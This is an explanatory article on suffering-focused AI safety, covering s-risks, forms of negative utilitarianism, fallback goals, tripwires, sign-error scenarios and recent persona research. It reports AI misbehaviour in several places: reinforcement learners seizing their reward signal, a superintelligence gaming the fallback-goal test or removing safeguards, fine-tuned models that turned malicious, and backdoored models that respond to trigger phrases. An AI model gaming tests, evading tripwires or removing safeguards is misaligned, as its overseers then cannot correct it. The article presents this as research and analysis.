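# Suffering-Focused Values as a Target for Advanced AI

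## What suffering-focused values and suffering risks are

Suffering-focused AI safety is a strand of research on advanced artificial intelligence that prioritises preventing severe suffering, especially on an astronomical scale. It addresses the question of what people should steer an AI toward if it is powerful enough to shape the whole future. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Lukas Gloor (2016) proposed that people identify the futures they least want and then look for ways to steer AI away from them. The usual answers instead describe a good future to aim for, such as a flourishing civilisation that spreads through space and lasts for billions of years.

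Gloor wrote that paper at the Foundational Research Institute, a small group that Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft software engineer, helped start in 2013. Many of the ideas go back to Tomasik's essays. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated a roughly 70% chance that human or posthuman settlement of space would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate doesn't count happiness. Tomasik still advised against fighting the people who want to settle space, and suggested a bargain in which they go ahead but take stronger precautions against suffering. Kaj Sotala, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later joined the Foundational Research Institute as an associate researcher. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*,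 set out the main definitions and the case for taking such risks seriously.

The institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. Staff kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism on near-term causes (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The center has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021. Its *Summer Update 2026* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes research on malevolent personas in AI models and on ways to make conflict between AI systems less catastrophic.

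In AI safety, alignment means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence is the most likely way for one to arise soon. A singleton could prevent almost any outcome, including vast suffering, but it could also cause such suffering, and alignment alone does not determine which would happen. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni considers alignment neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding the worst outcomes. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that an AI that follows society's present values could lock in their flaws.

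### Suffering-focused ethics and negative utilitarianism

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Most of these views are pluralist, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), meaning that the people who hold them think other things matter morally too.

Negative utilitarianism is the most precisely formulated branch of suffering-focused ethics. Like all utilitarians, its adherents judge acts by their outcomes, but they count only suffering or give it more weight than happiness. Classical utilitarians weigh the two equally and seek the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. The modern debate owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "from the moral point of view, pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". R. N. Smart coined the term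 "negative utilitarianism" in a critical reply to Popper.

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* to talk friends out of negative utilitarianism, which he sorts into four forms. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes much of the essay but matches each form with philosophers who defend something close to it.

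In the absolute form, only suffering counts. The lexical form gives happiness some weight, but no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, however small. ("Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.) The lexical threshold form gives suffering this priority only beyond a certain amount. In the weak form, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but it takes more happiness than a classical utilitarian would require.

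A case assembled from Ord's examples shows how they differ. A world full of love and joy is about to decline into one where the only pleasures are the mild ones of listening to muzak and eating potatoes. Someone can prevent this. In the first version, doing so causes no suffering. In the second, one person is pricked by a rose thorn, and in the third, a million people suffer extreme agony.

| Form of negative utilitarianism | No suffering | One pinprick | A million people in agony |
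|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Indifferent | Let the utopia sink | Let the utopia sink |
| Lexical | Save it | Let it sink | Let it sink |
| Lexical threshold | Save it | Save it | Let it sink, if the agony passes the threshold |
| Weak | Save it | Save it | Save it, if the utopia is large enough |

Ord thinks the top two rows alone are enough to sink those forms, and has further arguments against the others.

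### Four intuitions

A person can prioritize reducing suffering without accepting any of these formulas. Sotala and Gloor list four intuitions that all give extra weight to avoiding suffering and would fit many moral systems.

One suffering-focused value is priority to the worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. On this view, if one person lives in hellish conditions and another lives well, a small improvement for the first is worth more than an equal improvement for the second. If this priority is strong enough and covers every mind in the universe, it becomes a reason to prevent the very worst lives. Future technology makes that reason more important, because it might allow states of mind worse than any that present biology can produce.

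Another is the idea that morality is about making existing people happy, not about creating more happy people. The Center's essay illustrates it with two planets. On one, 1,000 beings live in misery, and a traveller could give them the means to live happily. The other is empty, and the traveller could fill it with a million happy beings. Many people would help the miserable thousand first. But most would refuse to keep 1,000 beings happy if doing so brought a million miserable ones into existence. So the misery of possible people seems to count in full, while their happiness seems to count much less.

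This intuition is hard to turn into a theory. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how difficult it is to find an acceptable theory on which adding a happy person is neutral. Christoph Fehige and David Benatar avoid the problem by taking the stronger view that a new life is neutral at best, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire.

The third intuition is that nothing can outweigh suffering as bad as torture. The Center's essay illustrates it with a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. The essay acknowledges that some people would take the torture, so the intuition is not universal, but it argues that accepting a trade-off for oneself differs from imposing it on others. Crossing hot sand to swim in the sea seems worth it. It is much less clear that the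 swimming would justify the pain if a computer ran a few painful hot-sand moments and many happy swimming moments as separate experiences, with no memory or anticipation connecting them, because whoever felt the sand would never get the swim. This seems to me the best of the essay's cases, although a classical utilitarian can reply that it only shows how much people care about whole lives.

The last intuition is that happiness is the absence of suffering, a view with roots in Buddhism and the philosophy of Epicurus. On this view, people pursue pleasure mainly to quiet cravings, which are themselves a mild form of suffering, and a contented mind lacks nothing. Suppose 1,000 monks sit in flawless meditation in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes, and nobody can save them. Pressing a button would flood the temple with a harmless drug that produces euphoria. Doing so seems nice but hardly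 urgent, whereas turning the mild pain of 1,000 people into agony would plainly be terrible. Critics object that a world of mere contentment would lose love, achievement and all other peak experiences. The essay concedes that people would find such a world lacking when they reflected on it, and leaves open how to weigh that judgment against moment-to-moment experience.

Sotala and Gloor wanted to establish only that many people would have reason to give high priority to preventing vast suffering, so they did not survey opposing intuitions.

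### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The scale is based on estimates of how many minds the future could hold. Sotala and Gloor cite one published estimate of 10²⁵ minds around a single star. If one in a billion of those minds suffered severely, the victims would outnumber the people alive today by more than a million to one.

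The concept of a suffering risk grew out of Bostrom's concept of an existential risk, any event that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In practice, most writers had extinction in mind. Sotala and Gloor argue that civilisations, like individuals, can meet fates worse than death. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated conditions such as incontinence or dependence on a feeding tube as worse than dying. They note that the patients were judging imagined conditions, but people who choose voluntary euthanasia offer firmer evidence.

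An s-risk need not be an existential risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term s-risk, gives the example of an s-risk that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. This is not an existential risk, because the civilisation still fulfils nearly all its potential. The essay defines s-risks as involving suffering in "cosmically significant amounts" relative to the future suffering that people can expect and influence, whereas Sotala and Gloor compare it with the suffering in Earth's past. A disaster that caused a thousand times more suffering than all of history might therefore be an s-risk by Sotala and Gloor's definition but not by the Center's, if the expected future holds far more suffering still.

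Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes, which can overlap:

- In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, a fraction of the population at some time suffers hellishly, and the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a **net suffering outcome**, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some time.
- In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, the miserable lives outnumber the happy ones across everyone who will ever live.

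To compare such outcomes with extinction, they use a deliberately crude calculus: +1 for a mostly happy life, −1 for a mostly unhappy one, and 0 for a life that never exists. If four of ten people are happy and six are unhappy, the sum is 4 − 6 = −2. This is worse than the 0 of an empty world, so it is a small example of net suffering. If the next generation has 100 members, 70 of them happy, it scores +40 and raises the running total to +38, so the bad period was temporary. If every generation instead repeats the first, the total falls by two each time and never recovers. This is the pan-generational case, the only one of the three that a classical utilitarian would reject under all circumstances, since the other two might be unavoidable in achieving still greater happiness.

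In *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Sotala gave an example of the astronomical kind: one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. If the galaxies have equal populations, the calculus gives 500 − 1 = +499, far better than extinction. The calculus counts lives and ignores intensity, so a life of torture counts the same as a rather gloomy one. A weak negative utilitarian who requires 1,000 happy lives to offset each tortured life gets 500 − 1,000 = −500. For a lexical threshold negative utilitarian, no number of happy galaxies would be enough. Sotala himself claimed only that people with any value system would probably want to avoid the suffering galaxy, even if they would not prefer extinction.

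### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

These disagreements matter most when people decide what to work on. In 2018, Gloor called a view downside-focused if, given what people know about the world, acting on it mainly means preventing bad futures, and upside-focused if it mainly means securing very good ones. Classical utilitarianism is symmetrical in theory, but Gloor classes it as upside-focused because its adherents can expect to have more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. It would become downside-focused if they came to believe that the future would be very bad and hard to improve by adding happiness.

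The Center's 2016 essay on astronomical suffering compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. Let R be the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering, and k the amount of happiness a person requires to offset one unit of suffering. Buying tickets makes sense only if R is greater than k. The essay puts R above 1, plausibly by a good margin, but rejects the estimate of 1,000,000 that some people had given in private as far too high. Gloor later guessed that a view becomes downside-focused when k is very roughly 100 for extreme suffering compared with extreme happiness, but urged caution about any such number.

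An early objection was that the distinction groups views oddly. A weak negative utilitarian and a classical utilitarian agree about most outcomes, and they have more in common with each other than either has with someone who thinks a pinprick outweighs utopia. Gloor replied that the grouping concerns practical priorities for the long-term future, where many different theories recommend similar work. That is a fair defence as long as readers don't take the labels to be moral theories.

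To show how the priorities diverge, Gloor imagines that 10% of futures are business as usual, with life on Earth continuing indefinitely as it is now, including its poverty, disease and factory farms. In another 10%, expansion into space goes very wrong and results in astronomical suffering and little or no happiness. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. A competing project would make the disaster in space less likely.

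If a business-as-usual future contains suffering *s* and an astronomical-suffering future contains *A*, the paradise project lowers expected suffering by 0.10*s*. Moving one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual lowers it by 0.01(*A* − *s*). The second reduction is larger when *A* exceeds 11*s*, and in Gloor's scenario *A* is vastly greater than that. Someone who mainly wants less suffering therefore does better by making astronomical suffering one percentage point less likely than by turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise.

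The percentages are stipulated, and Gloor thinks futures as bad as the one in the example are very rare. The comparison also assumes that somebody can shift the probability by that one point. An upside-focused reader would object that it leaves out happiness. That reader most values a paradise spread across many galaxies, and would still rank it near the top if 1% of its people lived in constant misery. A strongly downside-focused reader would rank the same future well down the scale toward disaster.

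Gloor still hopes that paradise comes about. The claim is about where people with these values should put their limited effort, and the Center's essay adds that very few others were working on the worst cases. It doesn't imply that people with these values should welcome every method of preventing suffering. If a future is happy except for one group in torment, almost every value system favours targeting that group's suffering, and only a few would approve of preventing the whole future to avoid that suffering.

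## How advanced AI could cause suffering, and the safeguards proposed

An AI that wiped out humanity might leave behind lifeless machinery or fill galaxies with minds in pain. Gloor based the 2016 paper on this difference and thanked Tomasik for the central idea. The worry is mostly about an AI that is indifferent to suffering. Almost any powerful AI would have reason to settle space, because more matter and energy help with nearly every goal, and it would build workers, factories and computers as it expanded. If its goals included nothing against suffering, even a slight gain in efficiency would be reason enough to build minds that suffer.

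Gloor sorts the bad outcomes by how much control the developers had. In some, the developers had full control and chose bad goals. In others, called near misses, the AI's values are almost what the developers intended, but the error may cause great suffering. In the rest, the developers had no control.

### Controlled AI with bad goals

A human-centred AI would ignore suffering in anything too unlike a human, such as simulated animals or its own internal processes. A retributive AI would carry out its makers' wish to punish people they hate. Gloor gives the example of religious fundamentalists who want to punish sinners.

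The developers might instead give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. If one person in a million were a sadist, 8,000 of the eight billion owners would be sadists. Other owners might be cruel without realizing it. Players of today's computer games kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, and opponents in future games might be able to suffer.

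Gloor's remaining case, a classical utilitarian AI, is less obvious because many thoughtful people share its goal. Such an AI would count suffering as bad, but also delay, since every moment without happy people is a loss. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom for an estimate of 10¹⁴ potential lives lost for each second of delay in settling space. The version of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) on his website instead gives more than 10¹³ lives per second for biological humans and about 10²⁹ for people simulated on computers.

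Suppose the AI can either send out construction robots that suffer or spend one more day designing robots that don't. If each second of delay forgoes 10¹⁴ lives, waiting a day forgoes about 8.6 × 10¹⁸. The AI would wait only if the robots' suffering outweighed the happiness all those people would have had. At 10¹³ lives per second, the delay would still forgo about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ lives.

Bostrom, however, concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, because cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But that advice is for people who still face the risk. A superintelligence that was already secure would gain little safety by waiting, so the losses from delay would count for much more.

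Gloor calls this AI "uncooperative". A cooperative AI, which valued happiness but also took account of people with suffering-focused values, might avoid most of the suffering by giving up perhaps no more than 15% of the happy simulations it would otherwise run. That percentage is a guess, but if it is roughly right, compromise could prevent most of the suffering without anyone having to persuade the AI's makers to adopt another moral theory.

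### Uncontrolled AI

An uncontrolled AI has goals that its makers never intended, or goals that they never intended to see take over the world. Gloor expected such goals to have little direct connection to sentient beings, unless the AI's design imitated the brain. The suffering would come from what the AI built to achieve its goals.

Some of this suffering might occur in suffering subroutines, processes inside a larger AI system that are themselves capable of suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue from evolution that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since something like it occurs in a wide variety of animals. A superintelligence designing robots or software agents might therefore use it too. Human societies contain people who object to needless suffering, but empathy evolved for reasons that may not apply to a singleton with no rivals or partners.

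Such workers might also feel little happiness to offset their pain. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that ran a command economy and met all its workers' needs would have more use for fear than for joy. This argument extrapolates far from a hypothesis about human emotions, and Gloor was unsure whether workers would perform at their best if they suffered.

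An AI could also cause suffering through mind crime, which means harming conscious minds that it simulates for its own purposes. It might simulate people in detail to study their psychology and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life many times on planet-sized computers to estimate how common aliens are and what they are likely to want, repeating the suffering of wild animals each time. If it then met another superintelligence, the two might compromise or fight over resources.

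When suffering is a by-product, as in these cases, an AI with a modest goal may cause far more of it than an AI with an ambitious one. Gloor, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea, compares the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment in AI safety, with a "paperclip protector". The maximiser's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, while the protector's is to keep one existing paperclip safe. Either AI could build a planet-sized computer to simulate alien civilisations, which would help it prepare to meet them. The maximiser would have to give up a planet's worth of paperclips to build the computer, but the protector would give up nothing, so even a minute improvement in its paperclip's chances would be reason enough to build it. The protector is therefore more likely to run the simulations, which could contain suffering minds.

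Gloor doubted the conclusion in a footnote. A protector may be easier to bargain with, so a maximiser could offer it some benefit in return for help making paperclips, which would give the protector a use for its spare resources. The argument also assumes that additional computations keep being useful. If the protector learned all it needed to know about aliens from ten simulations, room for a billion more would make no difference.

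### Whether capable minds must suffer

How much suffering this machinery would contain depends on what counts as suffering. In the 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala described Tomasik's very broad view that any kind of negative feedback may amount to some level of suffering. If so, almost any system that learned from its mistakes would suffer a little, and a careful designer could reduce the suffering but not remove it.

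Sotala thinks that a person can feel pain without suffering. On this account, pain is a signal that brings something into awareness, and suffering arises when the person doesn't want to be aware of it. People who exercise hard sometimes welcome the ache as a sign that they are pushing themselves. Grieving people, by contrast, suffer because they keep thinking of what they have lost and want the thought gone. The clearest evidence is pain asymbolia, a condition that can follow brain injury or the use of certain painkillers. People with it still feel pain and recognise it as pain, but it doesn't bother them.

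Sotala admitted having no rigorous philosophical argument for preferring this view to Tomasik's. Pain asymbolia seems to be good evidence that a human brain can register pain without suffering. It is much weaker evidence that a mind without aversion would avoid damage as reliably as a mind with it. This matters because an AI indifferent to suffering would choose the design without aversion only if it worked at least as well.

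The philosopher David Pearce has suggested minds motivated by differences between greater and lesser happiness, which he calls "gradients of bliss". Nobody knows whether that would work for every task, so Sotala and Gloor recommend research into the biological and computational basis of suffering. Suffering subroutines may be rare if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, but if very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI could create vast numbers of them without any special reason to.

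### Better values, and better-chosen safety work

Gloor first proposes influencing the values of the people who might control a superintelligence. Advocates can argue for concern about animals and about minds made of unfamiliar materials, and can persuade people with different values that they gain by working together. Donors can fund whichever AI project has the best values or the best approach to cooperation. This addresses the cruel and human-centred outcomes directly, but it depends on the developers keeping control, since an AI that escapes won't have their compassion. The favoured project may also lose the race, and supporters of other values can campaign too.

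Gloor's second proposal was that researchers deal with the worst potential failures first, so that later progress would be less likely to end in one. His concern was that partial progress on alignment could increase suffering if it turned an AI with goals irrelevant to sentient beings into a near miss. Researchers might ask, for instance, whether it is riskier to write out an AI's values explicitly or to have the AI work out what people would want after reflection, and whether corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, lowers the risk of astronomical suffering. Gloor left these questions open, and the plan fails if researchers rank the dangers wrongly or miss the worst one.

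A related proposal is to work on the AI designs whose failure would be worst. Most alignment researchers want the AI to get everything right, so they have reason to avoid designs that are hard to control. Someone who wants only to prevent the worst outcomes needs less control over the AI, and so can work on whichever design is most likely to produce superintelligence.

In 2016, after DeepMind's recent successes, Gloor thought this might be reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward signal. Such a system might seize control of the signal and set it permanently to the maximum. After that, it would have almost nothing left to do but protect the signal, much like the paperclip protector. Gloor suggested work on ways to interrupt these systems safely. The case for prioritising this work is only as strong as the protector argument. Gloor also warned that safety researchers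 must avoid speeding up the dangerous designs they study.

### Fallback goals and dummy goals

Fail-safe measures are meant to reduce the suffering that results if control of an AI fails. Gloor's main example is the fallback goal (called a "backup goal" in the 2016 paper), a simpler, less ambitious goal that the AI switches to if its main goal doesn't meet preset safety criteria.

A laboratory gives an AI the main goal *M* of creating the future that people would choose after careful thought. Before the AI acts outside the laboratory, it has to predict human verdicts on 10,000 possible futures. It passes if it gets at least 99% right and never rates as good a future that people found horrific. The fallback goal *F* is to keep the laboratory's computers running for thirty days, build nothing outside, simulate no minds and wait for correction. The programmers put both goals into one formula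 for the value *U* of an outcome:

*U* = *pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*

*p* is 1 if the AI passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose it gets 99.4% of the verdicts right but rates one horrific future as excellent. It fails, so *M* no longer affects the score. A plan to remake the galaxy that would have scored a million points under *M* now scores nothing. Waiting scores one point under *F*, so the AI waits while the developers look for the error.

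The single formula follows a suggestion in Tobias Baumann's essay *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which discusses Caspar Oesterheld's work on backup goals. If the switch is part of the AI's goal from the start, the AI may have less reason to resist it. In the invented case, however, the AI could gain almost a million points by cheating on the test, so the developers would have to prevent it from influencing *p*, which would be hard if the AI is a superintelligence. The test might also miss an error that appears only outside the 10,000 cases. Gloor also pointed to a political difficulty, since people with different values would need to agree on the criteria.

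The fallback goal can also be dangerous. Gloor wanted it to be unambitious, but under the protector argument, an unambitious goal may leave a superintelligence free to use all its remaining resources on precautions. That is why *F* has an end date and forbids outside construction and simulated minds. Baumann suggests making the fallback goal risk-averse, so that the AI prefers compromise to conflict with other agents, even if that means giving up some of what people value. Sotala and Gloor warn against using suffering reduction as the fallback goal, although it seems a natural choice, because it would invite extortion by other AIs.

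Dummy goals are meant for research groups that take no such precautions. Gloor imagines a standard goal for early experiments that is easy to program, gives researchers interesting problems for tracking an AI's progress, and leads to a tolerable result if the AI unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. Gloor names no goal that has these properties. The main obstacle, according to Baumann, is that a test environment has to be complex enough to challenge an advanced AI, and this complexity reintroduces danger. Baumann suggests, among other things, designing tests so that the AI doesn't need to model other minds, which would remove one way mind crime could occur. The safeguard would still depend on careless groups adopting the goal, and they are the least likely to do so.

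### From written goals to trained models

Baumann's essay extends Gloor's approach into worst-case AI safety, research on limiting the damage if alignment fails. One idea is a tripwire, which shuts the AI down if it takes a tempting opportunity set up as bait. The bait might be an apparent chance to gain power through extortion, or to gain a great deal by causing vast suffering. Another idea builds on a debate in which one team of AIs proposes a plan to a human judge and a second team attacks it. Baumann adds a third team to argue that the plan would cause an s-risk. Developers could also train separate neural networks to detect suffering; researchers at Cambridge had already built a system that assessed pain in sheep. Baumann warns that many or perhaps all of these measures might be infeasible. A superintelligence could recognise a tripwire, and any AI whose goals conflict with a safeguard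 has a reason to remove it.

Gloor proposed fallback and dummy goals on the assumption that someone writes down an AI's goal, but developers of today's leading models don't do this. They train a large language model to predict text, much of it written by humans, and then train it further to act as an assistant. Reinforcement learning plays a part, as Gloor expected, but there is no top-level goal to which a programmer could simply attach a second one. A model would have to learn a fallback goal through training, and developers would have to infer from its behaviour whether it had.

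Training on human writing also weakens Gloor's expectation that an uncontrolled AI's goals would have little to do with sentient beings. Niels Warncke's 2026 *Model Persona Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk treats a model's character as a mixture of personas, or clusters of traits that tend to occur together in its training text. These traits include spite, sadism and a taste for punishment. The center now worries mainly about AI that causes suffering deliberately, whereas Gloor's account of uncontrolled AI was mostly about suffering as a by-product. If an AI is misaligned, Warncke would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious.

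Experimental evidence suggests that bad traits can emerge together. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers from the Center on Long-Term Risk, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2026, up to 50% of responses were misaligned. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

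Daniel Tan and colleagues then developed inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character. Later work at the Center on Long-Term Risk found that instructions similar to the one used in training can still bring the trait back. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) also reports unpublished research on whether models become spiteful after training on zero-sum games.

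The recent work most similar to Gloor's fail-safe measures is *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025), which Stastny presented while employed at the center. Stastny's team trained three models to give harmful help when a trigger phrase appeared. The team then trained them, without the phrase, to prefer refusal, but also to prefer a useless answer to a useful harmful one. This greatly reduced the most harmful responses to the trigger, which ordinary safety training barely changed, but it also made the models slightly more willing to comply in general. Another researcher proposed a control that replaced the useless answer with a refusal in German. Stastny expected this to work quite well too, because training a model on improbable answers has very broad effects. The original result may therefore be due less to the models learning a milder way to fail than it first appears. Stastny was also very uncertain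 which traits people should want in a misaligned AI.

In July 2026, Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran released *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, which covers the lock-in of society's flawed values, misaligned AI, and human misuse of AI, such as for repressive surveillance and more efficient factory farming. They want governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep responsible human control, and cooperate internationally. Assessing effects on people and animals is feasible now, but the dispute between Tomasik and Sotala shows that no one is close to being able to assess suffering in the AI systems themselves. Human control helps only to the extent that the people in charge care about suffering.

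The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* makes a similar appeal, warning that AI could intensify conflict and concentrate power. Not everyone with these values is convinced that AI should come first. The Center's *Should suffering reducers focus on AI* describes deep uncertainty about whether, when and how AI will affect suffering in the long run. It recommends giving AI serious attention alongside other priorities, and suggests building the field of suffering-focused governance, which could be useful however the technology develops.

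## Whether an AI should be told to reduce suffering

A suffering-focused target for AI could mean three different things. The most literal is an AI whose only goal is to minimise suffering. None of the main writers on the subject recommends building one, partly because of the objection that it would end all life.

A milder target is an AI for which reducing suffering is one value among several. Gloor supports this, and in 2018 described a "compassionate" superintelligence that might still simulate history or use subroutines that could suffer, but would accept fewer or coarser simulations and slightly less efficient robots to reduce the suffering. Tomasik is less sure that programmers should try to write such concern into an AI. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution similarly asks its Claude models to weigh people's wellbeing and the welfare of any nonhuman beings whose interests matter morally,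 but doesn't rank preventing suffering above everything else. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining human oversight.

The remaining possibility is a design that avoids the worst outcomes without a full statement of what people value. Sotala and Gloor think getting every detail of human values right is much harder than giving an AI goals that keep it from creating a future worse than nothing. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and wants early AIs to contain no description of the worst outcomes. Gloor, who is among the people most worried about astronomical suffering, endorsed much the same advice in 2018.

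### Near misses

Their main reason is the risk of a near miss. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that an AI with almost the right values could cause much more suffering than one whose only goal is to make paperclips, because it would create many more of the kinds of creatures people sympathise with.

In the SignFlip scenario, programmers give an AI a perfect formula *V* for everything humanity values and tell it to maximise *V*. A cosmic ray then flips the sign in the AI's memory, so the AI maximises −*V* and fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people consider most evil. Tomasik hopes that this is unrealistic, and error-correcting memory would deal with the cosmic ray, but human slips are harder to rule out. In 2016 Charles Delavan, who worked for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, was asked about a suspicious email sent to the campaign's chairman.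 Delavan called it "legitimate", but later said the intended word was "illegitimate". Hackers got into the chairman's account, a harm that a reply of gibberish would not have caused.

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. There would be far less suffering than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

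An AI could also give too much weight to a value that people have really held. Sotala and Gloor mention that some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper sexual dreams. Such an AI might put that value above preventing pain.

In SignFlip, negative utilitarians, who care most about suffering, are no worse off than classical utilitarians, though they might seem to have the most to fear from a near miss. If *h* is happiness and *s* is suffering, a classical utilitarian AI maximises *h* − *s*, and an absolute negative utilitarian AI maximises −*s*. Reversing the signs gives *s* − *h* and *s*, so either AI does best by turning everything it controls into suffering. For comparison, Tomasik adds "positive utilitarianism", which counts only happiness.

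| What the AI is told to value | If the sign is reversed | If its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness minus suffering (classical) | It creates as much suffering as possible | It fills space with troubled minds |
| Less suffering (absolute negative) | It creates as much suffering as possible | It has no reason to create the minds |
| More happiness (positive) | It prevents happiness, but doesn't seek suffering | It fills space with troubled minds |

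No theory is safest in both cases. Tomasik jokes that SignFlip may be the only good argument for strict positive utilitarianism.

Near misses can also make moral advocacy backfire. If advocates convince humanity that insects matter, an AI with reversed values has a reason to torment ants and cockroaches. In MisconfiguredMinds, the problem is that animal minds may take less computing power to simulate than human ones. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Anyone who values a cow at more than 1/28 of a human would then think a universe of miserable cows worse than a universe of miserable people. Tomasik offers this only as a crude illustration, since the computing power needed to simulate a brain may depend on something other than its number of neurons.

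### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik also uses SignFlip to ask whether opposing suffering could do more harm than good. An AI designed to make more of something rare, such as paperclips, has little to lose from a sign error, because the universe would have contained hardly any paperclips anyway. Suffering is also rare compared with what advanced technology could create, so someone who wants less of it has little to gain if all goes well and an enormous amount to lose if the sign is wrong.

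Suppose that the future would by default contain 10⁻⁶, or one millionth, of the suffering that could possibly exist. Let *M* be that maximum and *p* the probability of a sign error. If an AI told to minimise suffering removes all of it when things go right, and creates the maximum when the sign is wrong, the expected amount is

*pM* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pM*

Expected suffering is 10⁻⁶*M* by default, so giving the AI this goal increases it whenever *p* is greater than one in a million. If *p* is one in 100,000, expected suffering is ten times the default.

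The result is sensitive to both assumptions about what the AI achieves. If a correctly working AI removes only half of the default suffering, the threshold falls to about one in two million. If an AI with reversed values causes only a thousandth of the maximum suffering before something stops it, the threshold rises to one in a thousand. With both changes, it is about one in 2,000. The default of 10⁻⁶ is only an example, and nobody has a good estimate of *p*. Developers could lower *p* by having independent teams specify the AI's values and check each other's work.

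A more serious difficulty is that the calculation leaves out the risk of a sign error in the default case. Any AI with broadly human values already regards torture as terrible, and if somebody reversed its goal, it would be about as dangerous as a reversed AI that had been told to reduce suffering. The calculation should count only the additional risk that comes from telling an AI to care about suffering. That addition may be close to zero for developers who have already decided to give an AI a full set of human values, but large for those who could instead build an AI that does one narrow job. The calculation is therefore a better argument against giving an early AI complete human values than against giving suffering more weight among them.

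Concern for suffering seems quite valuable to Tomasik, at least among people who can research these problems, and wider concern in society helps produce more such researchers. Tomasik is less sure whether to specify that concern in an AI.

### A sign error at OpenAI

Something like SignFlip has already happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in ways that people liked. Human labellers saw four continuations and chose the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model then learned to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from how it originally wrote.

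In theory, the best possible model under this scheme picks a continuation *y* of a passage *x* with probability proportional to

ρ(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*/β)

Here ρ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model would write *y* given *x*, *r* is the predicted human rating, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A high rating makes a continuation more likely, but the continuation still has to be something the original model might write.

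During one training run, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the model to write text that people would hate. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem when training had finished.

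The episode makes sign errors seem less far-fetched, since a skilled team made one and got output as bad as the ratings could measure. But it is little evidence of how often such an error would go uncorrected long enough to matter. Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed this one, and the model could only write text. Tomasik's scenario requires an AI that is already too powerful to switch off when people discover the mistake.

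### Keeping the worst outcomes out of the design

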